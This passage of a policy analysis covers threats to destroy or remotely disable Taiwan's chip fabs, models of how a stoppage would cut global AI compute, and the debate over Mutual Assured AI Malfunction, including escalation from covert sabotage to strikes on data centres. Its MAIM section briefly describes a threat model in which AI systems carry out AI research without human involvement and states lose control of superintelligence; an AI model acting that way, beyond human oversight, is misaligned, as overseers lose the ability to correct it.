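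Liu's argument is strongest for the first months and for the newest chips, since a leading-edge fab that suddenly lost its foreign suppliers would surely struggle to make anything it could sell. The argument is weaker for TSMC's older processes, which Chinese companies already know how to run with similar machines. A fab that never restarted could still be worth capturing, because China cannot legally buy EUV machines and could study the ones inside. Liu also had an interest in being believed, since his argument gives China less reason to invade and the United States less reason to bomb TSMC's fabs.

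### The reports of remote disabling

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan, citing people familiar with the matter (*ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan*, Bloomberg Law, 2024). American officials had privately raised the risk of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. When Dutch officials met ASML about the threat, the company assured them that it could shut the machines down remotely.

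Bloomberg's sources for the claim that EUV machines can be disabled remotely are all anonymous. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the American departments that Bloomberg contacted did not reply, according to the full text on TechCentral. Neither company appears to have confirmed the claim since. The report covers only EUV machines, so remote disabling would not directly affect TSMC's oldest processes.

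Later accounts have overstated Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg reported only that the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion, but McKinney writes that the Dutch government has rehearsed using the switch. Bloomberg also suggested that Liu had hinted at such an option in his CNN interview, but he said there that the fabs would stop because they needed foreign supplies, and he did not mention a switch.

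Nobody has said publicly who could order the ASML machines shut down, whether TSMC or Taiwan's government could veto that order, or whether anyone has tested the system. The system would have to work in wartime, when Taiwan's communications might be down. It is also unclear whether ASML could later switch the machines back on.

Disabling the machines remotely, if it is possible, would be far less harmful to Taiwan than demolition. TSMC could start repairing its production lines once an invasion had failed, without waiting for new machines. But China might also hope to get the machines working again, perhaps by pressuring the Dutch government as part of a peace deal. McKinney wants China to be certain that it could never use the fabs, but he nevertheless calls a remote shutdown a cleaner option than physical destruction. He thinks it carries less risk of an accident, and that the threat is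 more credible if a company and a government outside Taiwan are involved.

### When the threat would change China's decision

A simple model shows when a threat to destroy the fabs could matter. Suppose China's leaders weigh what they would gain from taking Taiwan against what the war would cost them. Let *V* be the value to them of Taiwan without fabs, *F* the extra value of working fabs, *p* the chance of capturing the fabs in a usable state, and *C* the cost of the war. Without a threat, China expects to gain *V* + *pF*. If it is certain that the fabs would be destroyed, it expects to gain only *V*. The threat therefore changes the decision only if

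***V* < *C* < *V* + *pF***

McKinney and Harris put more weight on the harm to China's factories than on the loss of a prize. The model can cover both, because working fabs would spare China some of that harm and *F* can include the saving. The units are arbitrary, and the war costs 90 in every row of the table:

| *V* | *F* | *p* | Expected gain without a threat | Expected gain if destruction is certain | Result |
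|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 100 | 80 | The threat prevents the invasion |
| 80 | 40 | 0.1 | 84 | 80 | China stays out with or without the threat |
| 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 120 | 100 | China invades with or without the threat |

With *V* = 80 and *F* = 40, the threat matters only if *p* is above 0.25. If China's leaders believe Liu, they put *p* well below that and the threat adds nothing. Several moderate doubts together would have the same effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fabs survive the fighting, a 50% chance that China then gets the supplies it needs, and a 50% chance that enough engineers cooperate. If these chances are independent, *p* is 0.125.

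China's beliefs about the fabs matter more here than the facts. A leader who wrongly thought China had a 50% chance of capturing usable fabs might invade and then find them useless. Some evidence suggests that people in China expect to gain from TSMC. McKinney cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, who in June 2022 called for China to seize the company to protect its industrial security. In August 2026, according to yam News, a social media account linked to Beijing proposed guaranteeing TSMC's management autonomy after unification and connecting it to the mainland market. The account apparently assumed that the company would still be operating. But an economist and a social media account are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping believes.

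According to the think tank Defense Priorities, a deterrent's effectiveness depends on how severe the threat is and how likely it is to be carried out. In the model, if China puts the chance of destruction at *q*, its expected gain is *V* + (1 − *q*)*pF*. With the values in the first row of the table, the threat works only if *q* is above 0.5. If China were certain of capturing usable fabs unless they were destroyed, *q* would have to be above 0.75. The more China expects to gain from the fabs, the more credible the threat has to be.

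### Objections to destroying the fabs

Sacks objects that China's reasons for wanting Taiwan have little to do with chips, so the loss of TSMC would not stop an invasion. Critics of the silicon shield make the same objection. This is the case in the third row of the table, where China values Taiwan, even without its fabs, more than what it would lose in a war.

McKinney replies that the costs of an invasion have held China back for 75 years and that chips are now part of the calculation. But if China is already holding back, the threat would be useful only if the balance later shifted in favour of war, and by less than *pF*. In the example, that margin is only 4 when *p* is 0.1, compared with 20 when *p* is 0.5.

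The most obvious objection is the harm to Taiwan. TSMC's market value exceeds Taiwan's annual GDP, and the company is a source of national pride. Michèle Flournoy, a former American under secretary of defence, also objected in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway. He has a point about the first year, since Bloomberg Economics assumes that even a blockade would cut the world off from all of Taiwan's chips.

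Most of the extra harm from demolishing the fabs would come after the war, because undamaged fabs might restart within months of a peace that restored their supplies, while demolished ones would take years to rebuild. This would matter most if the invasion failed, since a mechanism that automatically destroyed the fabs at the start of the fighting could leave Taiwan independent but without its main industry. Waiting until defeat was certain would avoid that, but Chinese troops might reach the fabs first.

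*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, a critique in The National Interest, adds that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles. Losing the plants would matter less in a short war, because a chip takes about half a year to make and test and Taiwan would mostly fight with missiles it already had. The article favors an embargo on chip exports to China instead, which would leave the plants intact.

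Making the threat credible is a harder problem. Once the invasion has begun, the threat has failed, and Taiwan's leaders would gain little from carrying it out. They might prefer to keep the fabs to bargain with or to preserve jobs. China knows this, and Chiu's statement gave it another reason to doubt the threat. The automatic mechanism is meant to remove the choice, but it could destroy the fabs through an accident or a false alarm, and a government would need great confidence in it to accept that risk.

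McKinney and Harris argued that refusing even to consider such a threat would show Beijing that Taiwan was unwilling to take risks to defend itself. Critics in The National Interest replied that a signal is not effective just because it requires sacrifice.

The proposal has strained relations between Taiwan and the United States. McKinney says that sources linked to China spread the claim that America intended to blow up TSMC, usually without mentioning that this would follow a Chinese invasion. In January 2025 a spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said that some Americans saw TSMC as a piece of meat on a chopping block, to destroy if they could not have it (Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025)). McKinney objects that he and Harris never proposed that the United States act alone. That is true of their paper, but O'Brien and Colby had made many statements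 that Chinese propagandists could quote.

Yadav and Reason point out that Taiwan might take American advice to destroy the fabs as a sign that the United States did not intend to fight. They also think Washington would have less reason to launch a counter-offensive once the fabs were gone. If so, the threat could cause the war it was meant to prevent, by lowering the cost China expects from invading. In the second row of the table, China stays out because a war costs it 90 and gains it only 84. If the threat made American intervention so unlikely that the expected cost fell to 75, China would invade for the 80 that Taiwan was worth without its fabs.

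### Evacuating the engineers

The United States and its allies could try to evacuate the engineers who know how to run the fabs, so that China couldn't use their expertise. McKinney and Harris included evacuation in their plan, but it could also replace demolition. Evacuation alone would leave the buildings and machines in place, and engineers who escaped could help build or run plants elsewhere. If Taiwan survived, they could go home and restart production.

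Even a partial evacuation could have an effect. In the first row of the table, China would hold back if the loss of staff reduced *p* from 0.5 to below 0.25. Some of TSMC's roughly 90,000 employees are much harder to replace than others. If a tenth of the employees left with three relatives each, allied governments would have to move about 36,000 people, which would take 120 flights with 300 passengers each. They could manage this while the airports are open.

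An evacuation of engineers would be hard to time. Few would leave their homes over a crisis that might pass, and if many did, TSMC might have to halt production before China attacked. The departures could also frighten the people who stayed. If the government waited until an invasion was certain, missiles or a blockade might already have closed the routes out. Some engineers would refuse to leave without their relatives or would prefer to stay and defend the island.

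Yadav and Reason consider an evacuation unlikely, mainly because the organisers would have to correctly identify the irreplaceable staff, who would have to be willing to return if needed. Identifying them seems manageable because TSMC must know which engineers it depends on, although a list of their names would also be valuable to China. Timing looks like the bigger obstacle.

An evacuation would leave China with the machines, the documents and any remaining staff. These would help China less than a working TSMC would, but more than a ruined one. The case for adding demolition to evacuation and sanctions therefore rests largely on what China could learn from the captured equipment over many years. Taiwan would have to weigh the benefit of preventing that against the certain loss of its fabs, including in a war it might win.

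## What a long stoppage in Taiwan would do to the supply of AI compute

If a blockade, a bombardment or deliberate demolition stopped Taiwan's fabs, the AI chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep working. The first loss would be growth in the world's AI compute (computing power for AI). That would matter a great deal, because AI compute more than doubled in the past year and AI companies have planned for it to keep growing.

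### How much AI compute there is

The compute stock is the AI chips already installed, and the compute flow is the new chips produced in each period. Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many low-precision operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales* that this measure is an imperfect guide to real performance, and that most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

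By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e, of which about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In *AI chips*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace holds through December, the stock will be about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026. Sales figures suggest a similar total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, and shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million in the third quarter.

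Growth of 2.6 times a year means doubling every 8.7 months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter doubles every nine months. When growth is steady, total compute and quarterly sales double at the same rate, so the two estimates agree well. In January Epoch AI put the doubling time at seven months, as Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. That estimate covered growth since 2022, including 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

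Taiwan's share of accelerator production is harder to find. The security website Lawfare says that Taiwan makes "virtually all" of the leading AI chips. The usual figure of about 90%, repeated in the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, covers the most advanced logic chips of all kinds. According to the consultancy Chmura, 94% of American imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan in January 2026, though that figure presumably includes gaming chips.

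According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 0.88 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, under 3% of the roughly 32 million that the world will add. Nearly all the rest depends on TSMC's plants in Taiwan for manufacturing, packaging or both. Taiwan's share of new AI compute could therefore be as high as 97%, and a rough estimate of 90% allows for some work done elsewhere.

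### The shortfall after a stoppage

Suppose the stock is *K* when the stoppage begins and would normally double every *D* months. After *d* months it would have grown to *K* × 2^(*d*/*D*), so the new chips would have made up *K* × (2^(*d*/*D*) − 1) of it. A stoppage that removes a share *s* of production removes the same share of those new chips. Dividing this loss by the stock the world would have had gives

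**shortfall = *s*(1 − 2^(−*d*/*D*))**

With *s* = 0.9 and *D* = 9, a three-month stoppage leaves the stock 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−1/3)) = 19% below trend, and a twelve-month stoppage leaves it 54% below. The table compares this with faster and slower growth:

| Length of stoppage | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 23% | 19% | 14% |
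| 6 months | 40% | 33% | 26% |
| 12 months | 63% | 54% | 45% |
| 24 months | 82% | 76% | 68% |

Faster growth makes the shortfall larger because more of the expected compute would come from chips not yet made. Using the latest estimate of the doubling time, 8.7 months, barely changes the middle column, raising the twelve-month figure to 55%. If Taiwan's share is 97% instead of 90%, the twelve-month figure is about 59%.

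A stock of 52 million H100e at the end of 2026 would normally grow to about 131 million by the end of 2027. If Taiwan produced nothing that year, the stock would reach only about 60 million. That is 15% more than when the stoppage began, but the stock would normally have reached that level about ten months earlier.

### Chips in transit, ruined wafers and failing hardware

The formula assumes that chips start running as soon as they leave the factory, that none ever fail and that production recovers instantly. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation. Running compute would therefore keep growing for a few months after deliveries stopped, by about a quarter in total. This lag would delay the shortfall by about three months but not reduce it, so a twelve-month halt in deliveries would still leave running compute 54% below trend.

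Ruined wafers could increase the shortfall, since a fab that lost all its wafers would ship nothing for about three months after restarting. A three-month stoppage would then mean six months without output and a shortfall of 33% instead of 19%.

Stocks of finished accelerators would help most in a short stoppage. A month's worth held outside Taiwan would reduce the three-month shortfall from 19% to about 12%, but the twelve-month shortfall only from 54% to 51%.

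Old chips also wear out, and Epoch AI's totals do not subtract the ones that have failed. Epoch AI says a typical Nvidia chip probably lasts three to six years. But because sales have grown so fast, about 85% of the stock is less than two years old. If every chip failed after three years, the twelve-month shortfall would rise from 54% to about 58%, while a six-year lifespan would hardly change it. Owners would have a good reason to keep old chips running longer, provided they could get spare parts.

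A slow recovery would do more harm than failing chips. If Taiwan's production stopped for six months and then climbed steadily back to its earlier trend over the next six, the shortfall in AI compute would be 33% at the restart. It would keep rising to about 40%, because output would still be too low during the first half of the climb, and would be 36% at the end of the year. If production instead recovered fully right after the six-month stoppage, the shortfall would be down to 21% by then.

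How long the compute shortfall lasts depends on how much growth in chip production the stoppage prevented. If production returns to its old trend, the percentage shortfall halves every nine months as total compute grows. If production only returns to its level before the stoppage and then grows at the old rate, compute stays behind schedule permanently and the percentage shortfall never falls. The second case seems more likely after a long blockade, which would also interrupt the construction of new fabs.

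To close the gap completely, chipmakers would have to grow faster than before. They were already struggling to keep up in January 2026. That month, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that their bottleneck was TSMC's silicon, not power, according to Stratechery.

### Why the scarcest part sets the limit

An accelerator needs a processor, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits output. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. AI chips used only a small share of the world's advanced processor dies that year, so TSMC could have lost a good deal of its wafer production and still made as many accelerators, if it had cut supply to phone makers instead.

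That cushion of non-AI production is shrinking. AI-related wafers make up just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC’s most advanced production lines*. If TSMC lost a third of its 3-nanometre output to an accident or attack in 2026, it could in principle protect every AI customer by cutting off the others. In 2027 the same loss would reduce AI output by more than a fifth even if non-AI customers got no wafers. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of smartphone production on these lines to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors. That is 12% of the 5.9 million AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026.

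Packaging has no comparable reserve of capacity to divert from other products, because AI chips already use over 90% of the most important kind. Losing half of that capacity would cut the supply of new accelerators by roughly half, even if every fab kept running.

South Korean plants could go on making HBM during a stoppage in Taiwan, but Nvidia would have few processors to attach it to. Apple faced a similar mismatch in 2026, when TSMC was holding $1 billion worth of finished iPhone chips because Apple's assemblers could not get enough memory, according to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*. A stockpile of HBM could speed up the recovery, but the capacity of the packaging lines would limit how quickly it could be used. Memory makers might also switch to ordinary memory during the stoppage and then need time to switch back.

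### Who would go short

Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the compute then running.

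Owning chips would matter more in a shortage. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses slightly under half of Google's compute, so Google could give it more by taking chips from other products. OpenAI would depend on its contracts with cloud companies, which might keep the chips for themselves or charge much more when the contracts expired. Small companies and universities that rent chips by the hour or month would probably lose access first.

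The largest chip buyers would also have an advantage if Taiwan could still make some accelerators. According to *Here's Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI's Explosive Growth* (Duprey, 2026), Nvidia has secured over half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity through 2027, while Google reportedly cut its 2026 production target for TPUs from 4 million to 3 million because it could not get enough of that capacity. A start-up designing its own chip would have little chance of getting packaging during a stoppage, since even Google cannot get all it wants in a normal year.

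Companies use compute both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. Suppose they split it equally and demand from customers also doubles every nine months. With 90% of production gone, the stock would be 10% larger after nine months, and customers would need 91% of it. Training would have a fifth of the compute it had at the start. Companies would probably raise prices or limit use before they let training fall so far. But training is easier to postpone than serving customers, because customers pay now, and a company whose rivals were equally short of chips would have less reason to fear falling behind.

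Customers might still feel the shortage more than the formula suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its basic computing capacity. The estimate accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as chip speed. At that rate, a twelve-month stoppage would leave this capacity 70% below trend (0.9 × (1 − 1/4.6)). Better software would make up for some of the loss.

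Prices would rise because there is no spare supply to absorb a shock. Executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all said in late 2025 that they had more demand for AI than they could serve, according to Stratechery. Chip prices can rise sharply even without a stoppage. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that the price of ordinary memory chips rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, mainly because manufacturers had moved production to HBM.

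The rise in compute prices after a long stoppage would depend on how much users cut back as prices rose. If a 1% increase in price reduced use by 1%, compute would have to cost 2.2 times as much as it otherwise would to reduce demand by 54%. If a 1% increase reduced use by only 0.5%, the price would have to be nearly five times as high. The large cloud companies would lose their planned growth but could earn more from the chips they already owned, while companies that rent compute would have to pay the higher prices.

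### Whether the West would lose more than China

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI chips may come to define a nation's power and that making them at home would avoid the risk of depending on Taiwan. If that is right, a stoppage would seem to hurt the West more than China, because the West has more AI chips on order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict over Taiwan would threaten the American AI industry.

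In absolute terms, the United States would lose more compute than China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI. At those shares, the United States will have about 37 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 5 million. The United States would normally add about 57 million more in 2027, and a year-long stoppage would remove nearly all of that addition.

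The United States would probably also lose proportionally more compute than China, though this is less certain. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and that supply would end if TSMC stopped making them. But Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If half of China's new compute came from plants unaffected by the stoppage, and its stock normally doubled every nine months, a year-long stoppage would leave China 30% below trend, compared with nearly 60% for the United States.

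The United States would still keep its lead despite losing more. If it got no new chips for a year while Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate, the American advantage would shrink only from about seven to one to about six to one. This fits the findings of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), a review of 43 war games about AI by their organisers. It found that disruptions to chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. The games are weak evidence, since their outcomes depend on the rules and on who was playing.

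Huawei's output is low partly because it depends on foreign parts. Its main AI chip in 2025 used processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, about 510,000 need HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI assumes the stockpiles will run out by the end of the year. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

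A stoppage in 2027 would have little direct effect on Huawei's chip supply, because export controls have already cut it off from TSMC. But Huawei makes too few chips for China to catch up quickly. If it produced 1% of what Nvidia would have made while growing 2.5-fold a year, it would add about 2 million H100 equivalents in 2027 and 2028 together. Even if the United States got no new chips in those two years, it would still have about five times as much compute as China.

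A war could also disrupt Chinese chipmaking. Chinese fabs still depend on foreign chipmaking machines, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains, and a war would probably end the supply of parts and repairs for them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online forum post, argues that it would be hard to cut off Chinese production without bombing the fabs, but that may be true only for the first months.

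China could retaliate by restricting exports of equipment, materials and rare earths, which could slow an American attempt to replace Taiwan's output. More than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

China would lose more GDP than the West. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. China's factories put huge numbers of ordinary chips into phones, cars and appliances. The United States could still lose more AI compute, because it has most of the AI data centres.

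The balance could shift towards China over a longer period. With Taiwan's plants shut, Huawei might be the world's largest producer of new AI chips, even at its current output. It might also get HBM more easily on the black market, since Nvidia would need less of it. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China became independent of Taiwan's plants significantly sooner than the United States, the latter would be much more vulnerable to a disruption. China is nearer to that independence, but mostly because it has had to make do with fewer and weaker chips.

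A stoppage alone would let China overtake the United States only if Taiwan's fabs stayed shut for years. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year from 2027, much faster than Epoch AI thinks it can, China would not match today's American stock of 37 million H100e until early 2031. China could catch up sooner if American chips failed, since many of them would be four or more years old by then. But TSMC says it takes less than four years to build a new fab.

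## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's AI project

A government that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it. The best-known account of such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the US-based Center for AI Safety, set it out in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Most of the threats concern data centres, and chip plants are only a small part of the published argument.

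### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled it might develop new weapons faster than anyone else and even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. They think rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and act to prevent it.

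They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that rivals could never close.

The other main premise is that sabotage is easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building a very large one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or insiders could still reach it. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

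They deny advocating attacks, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of mutual assured destruction (MAD), the threat that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating nuclear reply. The comparison is loose, because under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens an attack to stop a rival from getting too far ahead.

The threatened responses escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on the project and might then sabotage it covertly, making the damage look like ordinary technical trouble. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and then to physical attacks on the same sites. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

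They also set conditions for keeping this standoff stable. Each side has to know the steps and believe that the other would take them, or it might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should keep large numbers of AI chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes, who may not be deterred by threats. They should leave their data centres vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, and build the largest ones far from cities. Inspections should help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. The standoff is meant to buy time until states can develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

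### Whether chip plants are a target

Hendrycks and colleagues name fabs as a target only once, when they list insiders tampering with "AI chip fabrication facilities" as an example of covert sabotage. Their example of an escalation ladder leaves fabs out, and the only targets they give for physical attack are data centres and power plants. MAIM as published therefore includes covert sabotage inside a fab but no open attack on one, unless the attack counts as part of broader hostilities.

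Elsewhere they treat fabs as something to protect, because they fear that an invasion of Taiwan could give China a decisive advantage in AI.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, went slightly further in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics. They argued that powerful states could cut off a rival's supply of advanced AI hardware "for months or years" because the supply chains are so fragile. They did not say whether a state would do this by sabotage, a blockade or export controls.

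### What attacking fabs would add

The best argument for threatening fabs is that a rival could otherwise replace the chips it lost. If an attack destroyed a data centre with the computing power of 1 million H100s, the world's chipmakers could produce that much again in 11 days at the 2026 rate, so a government that gave its own AI project priority could soon have new chips. If 90% of production had also stopped, replacing them would take nearly four months of the world's remaining output. But the government could still take chips from other users, since 1 million H100s would be only about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2026.

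Attacking only the fabs would be a poor way to stop a project close to success, because chips already in packaging, testing or installation would keep reaching data centres for about six months. If the project needed only that long for recursive self-improvement, it could finish before the attack reduced its supply of new chips.

Fabs also do not meet most of the conditions for a stable standoff. Nobody can move TSMC's existing plants away from Taiwan's cities. The same plants make processors for phones and ordinary AI services, so even perfect inspections would not let an attacker spare harmless users. The damage would also spread to allies and neutral countries. If China attacked Taiwan's fabs to stop an American project, it would cut off the supply of chips to its own factories.

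Huawei can no longer buy from TSMC, so the United States would have to attack fabs on the Chinese mainland, the territory of a nuclear power, to stop a Chinese project that relied on Huawei's chips. Even if the attacks stopped all of Huawei's production for a year, China would lose new chips equivalent to less than 1 million H100s, compared with an existing stock equivalent to about 5 million. Attacks on fabs could slow a rival over several years, but they are badly suited to the emergency that MAIM is meant to address.

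### The critics and the 2025 reply

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than competing American models. Arnold also notes that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites.

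A state that knows too little about a rival's AI work could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. For instance, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Each side might strike early because it feared that the other was about to. More spying would not necessarily help, because the same spies could steal the rival's technology.

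Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but the threat works only if a rival expects the saboteur to recognise a dangerous project. Until the inspections exist, the saboteur has to rely on spies to do that.

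A related criticism is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human help, is a clear enough line to draw. They think rivals would plainly be justified in disrupting it. They also argue that vague lines can deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly what would qualify, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

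Neither answer is fully convincing. A company can hand its research over to AI systems one task at a time, and outsiders would struggle to tell when people had stopped making any important decisions. The power grid example also weakens the case for MAIM, because open cyberattacks on power plants are one of its steps. If the American nuclear threat protects the grid, it should also discourage those attacks.

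David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs if a recursion turned out to be faster.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that the threat gives a state little reason to stop, because it would lose its AI programme by giving in and would lose little more if it carried on and a rival sabotaged it.

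A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *L* what a sabotaged state loses beyond what it would have given up by stopping voluntarily, such as wrecked hardware. A state that carries on expects to gain (1 − *q*)*W* and to lose *qL*. The threat therefore deters it only if

***L* > *W*(1 − *q*)/*q***

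If *W* is 100 and sabotage works nine times out of ten, *L* has to be above 11 for the threat to deter. If it works half the time, *L* has to be above 100. If Rehman and colleagues are right that *L* is close to zero, even sabotage that almost always worked would fail to deter. An attack on fabs would make *L* much larger, because the victim's whole economy would lose chips. But the attacker would usually share that loss, so the threat would be harder to believe.

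Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and others would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. They hope MAIM will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint. The delay would count as a success if states used the time to negotiate.

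The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a missile strike on an American data centre to be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance in AI to risking a war. The United States could make sabotage less attractive by promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) without clear rules.

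Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through AI is itself an act of aggression, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. They also argue that an anonymous attack stops a project just as well as one with a known culprit. But the victim of an anonymous attack could retaliate against the wrong country. The victim may also not accept that the sabotage was justified, even if it was.

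### Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Wildeford and Delaney wrote that the world regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. On 1 March 2026, the day after Iran's war with the United States and Israel began, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

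Drones directly hit two of the sites, both in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said a nearby explosion had damaged the third, in Bahrain. Iranian media claimed that the Bahrain site had serious structural damage and fires, according to Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage.

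AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so a region can survive losing one. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Several large Emirati banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions. AWS advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said the most sensitive government work stays in the United States, but some contractors' data might have been affected. Iranian sources cited by Newsmax described a broader campaign against American technology infrastructure. In April the Guards threatened Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Google and other American companies with operations in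 the Middle East.

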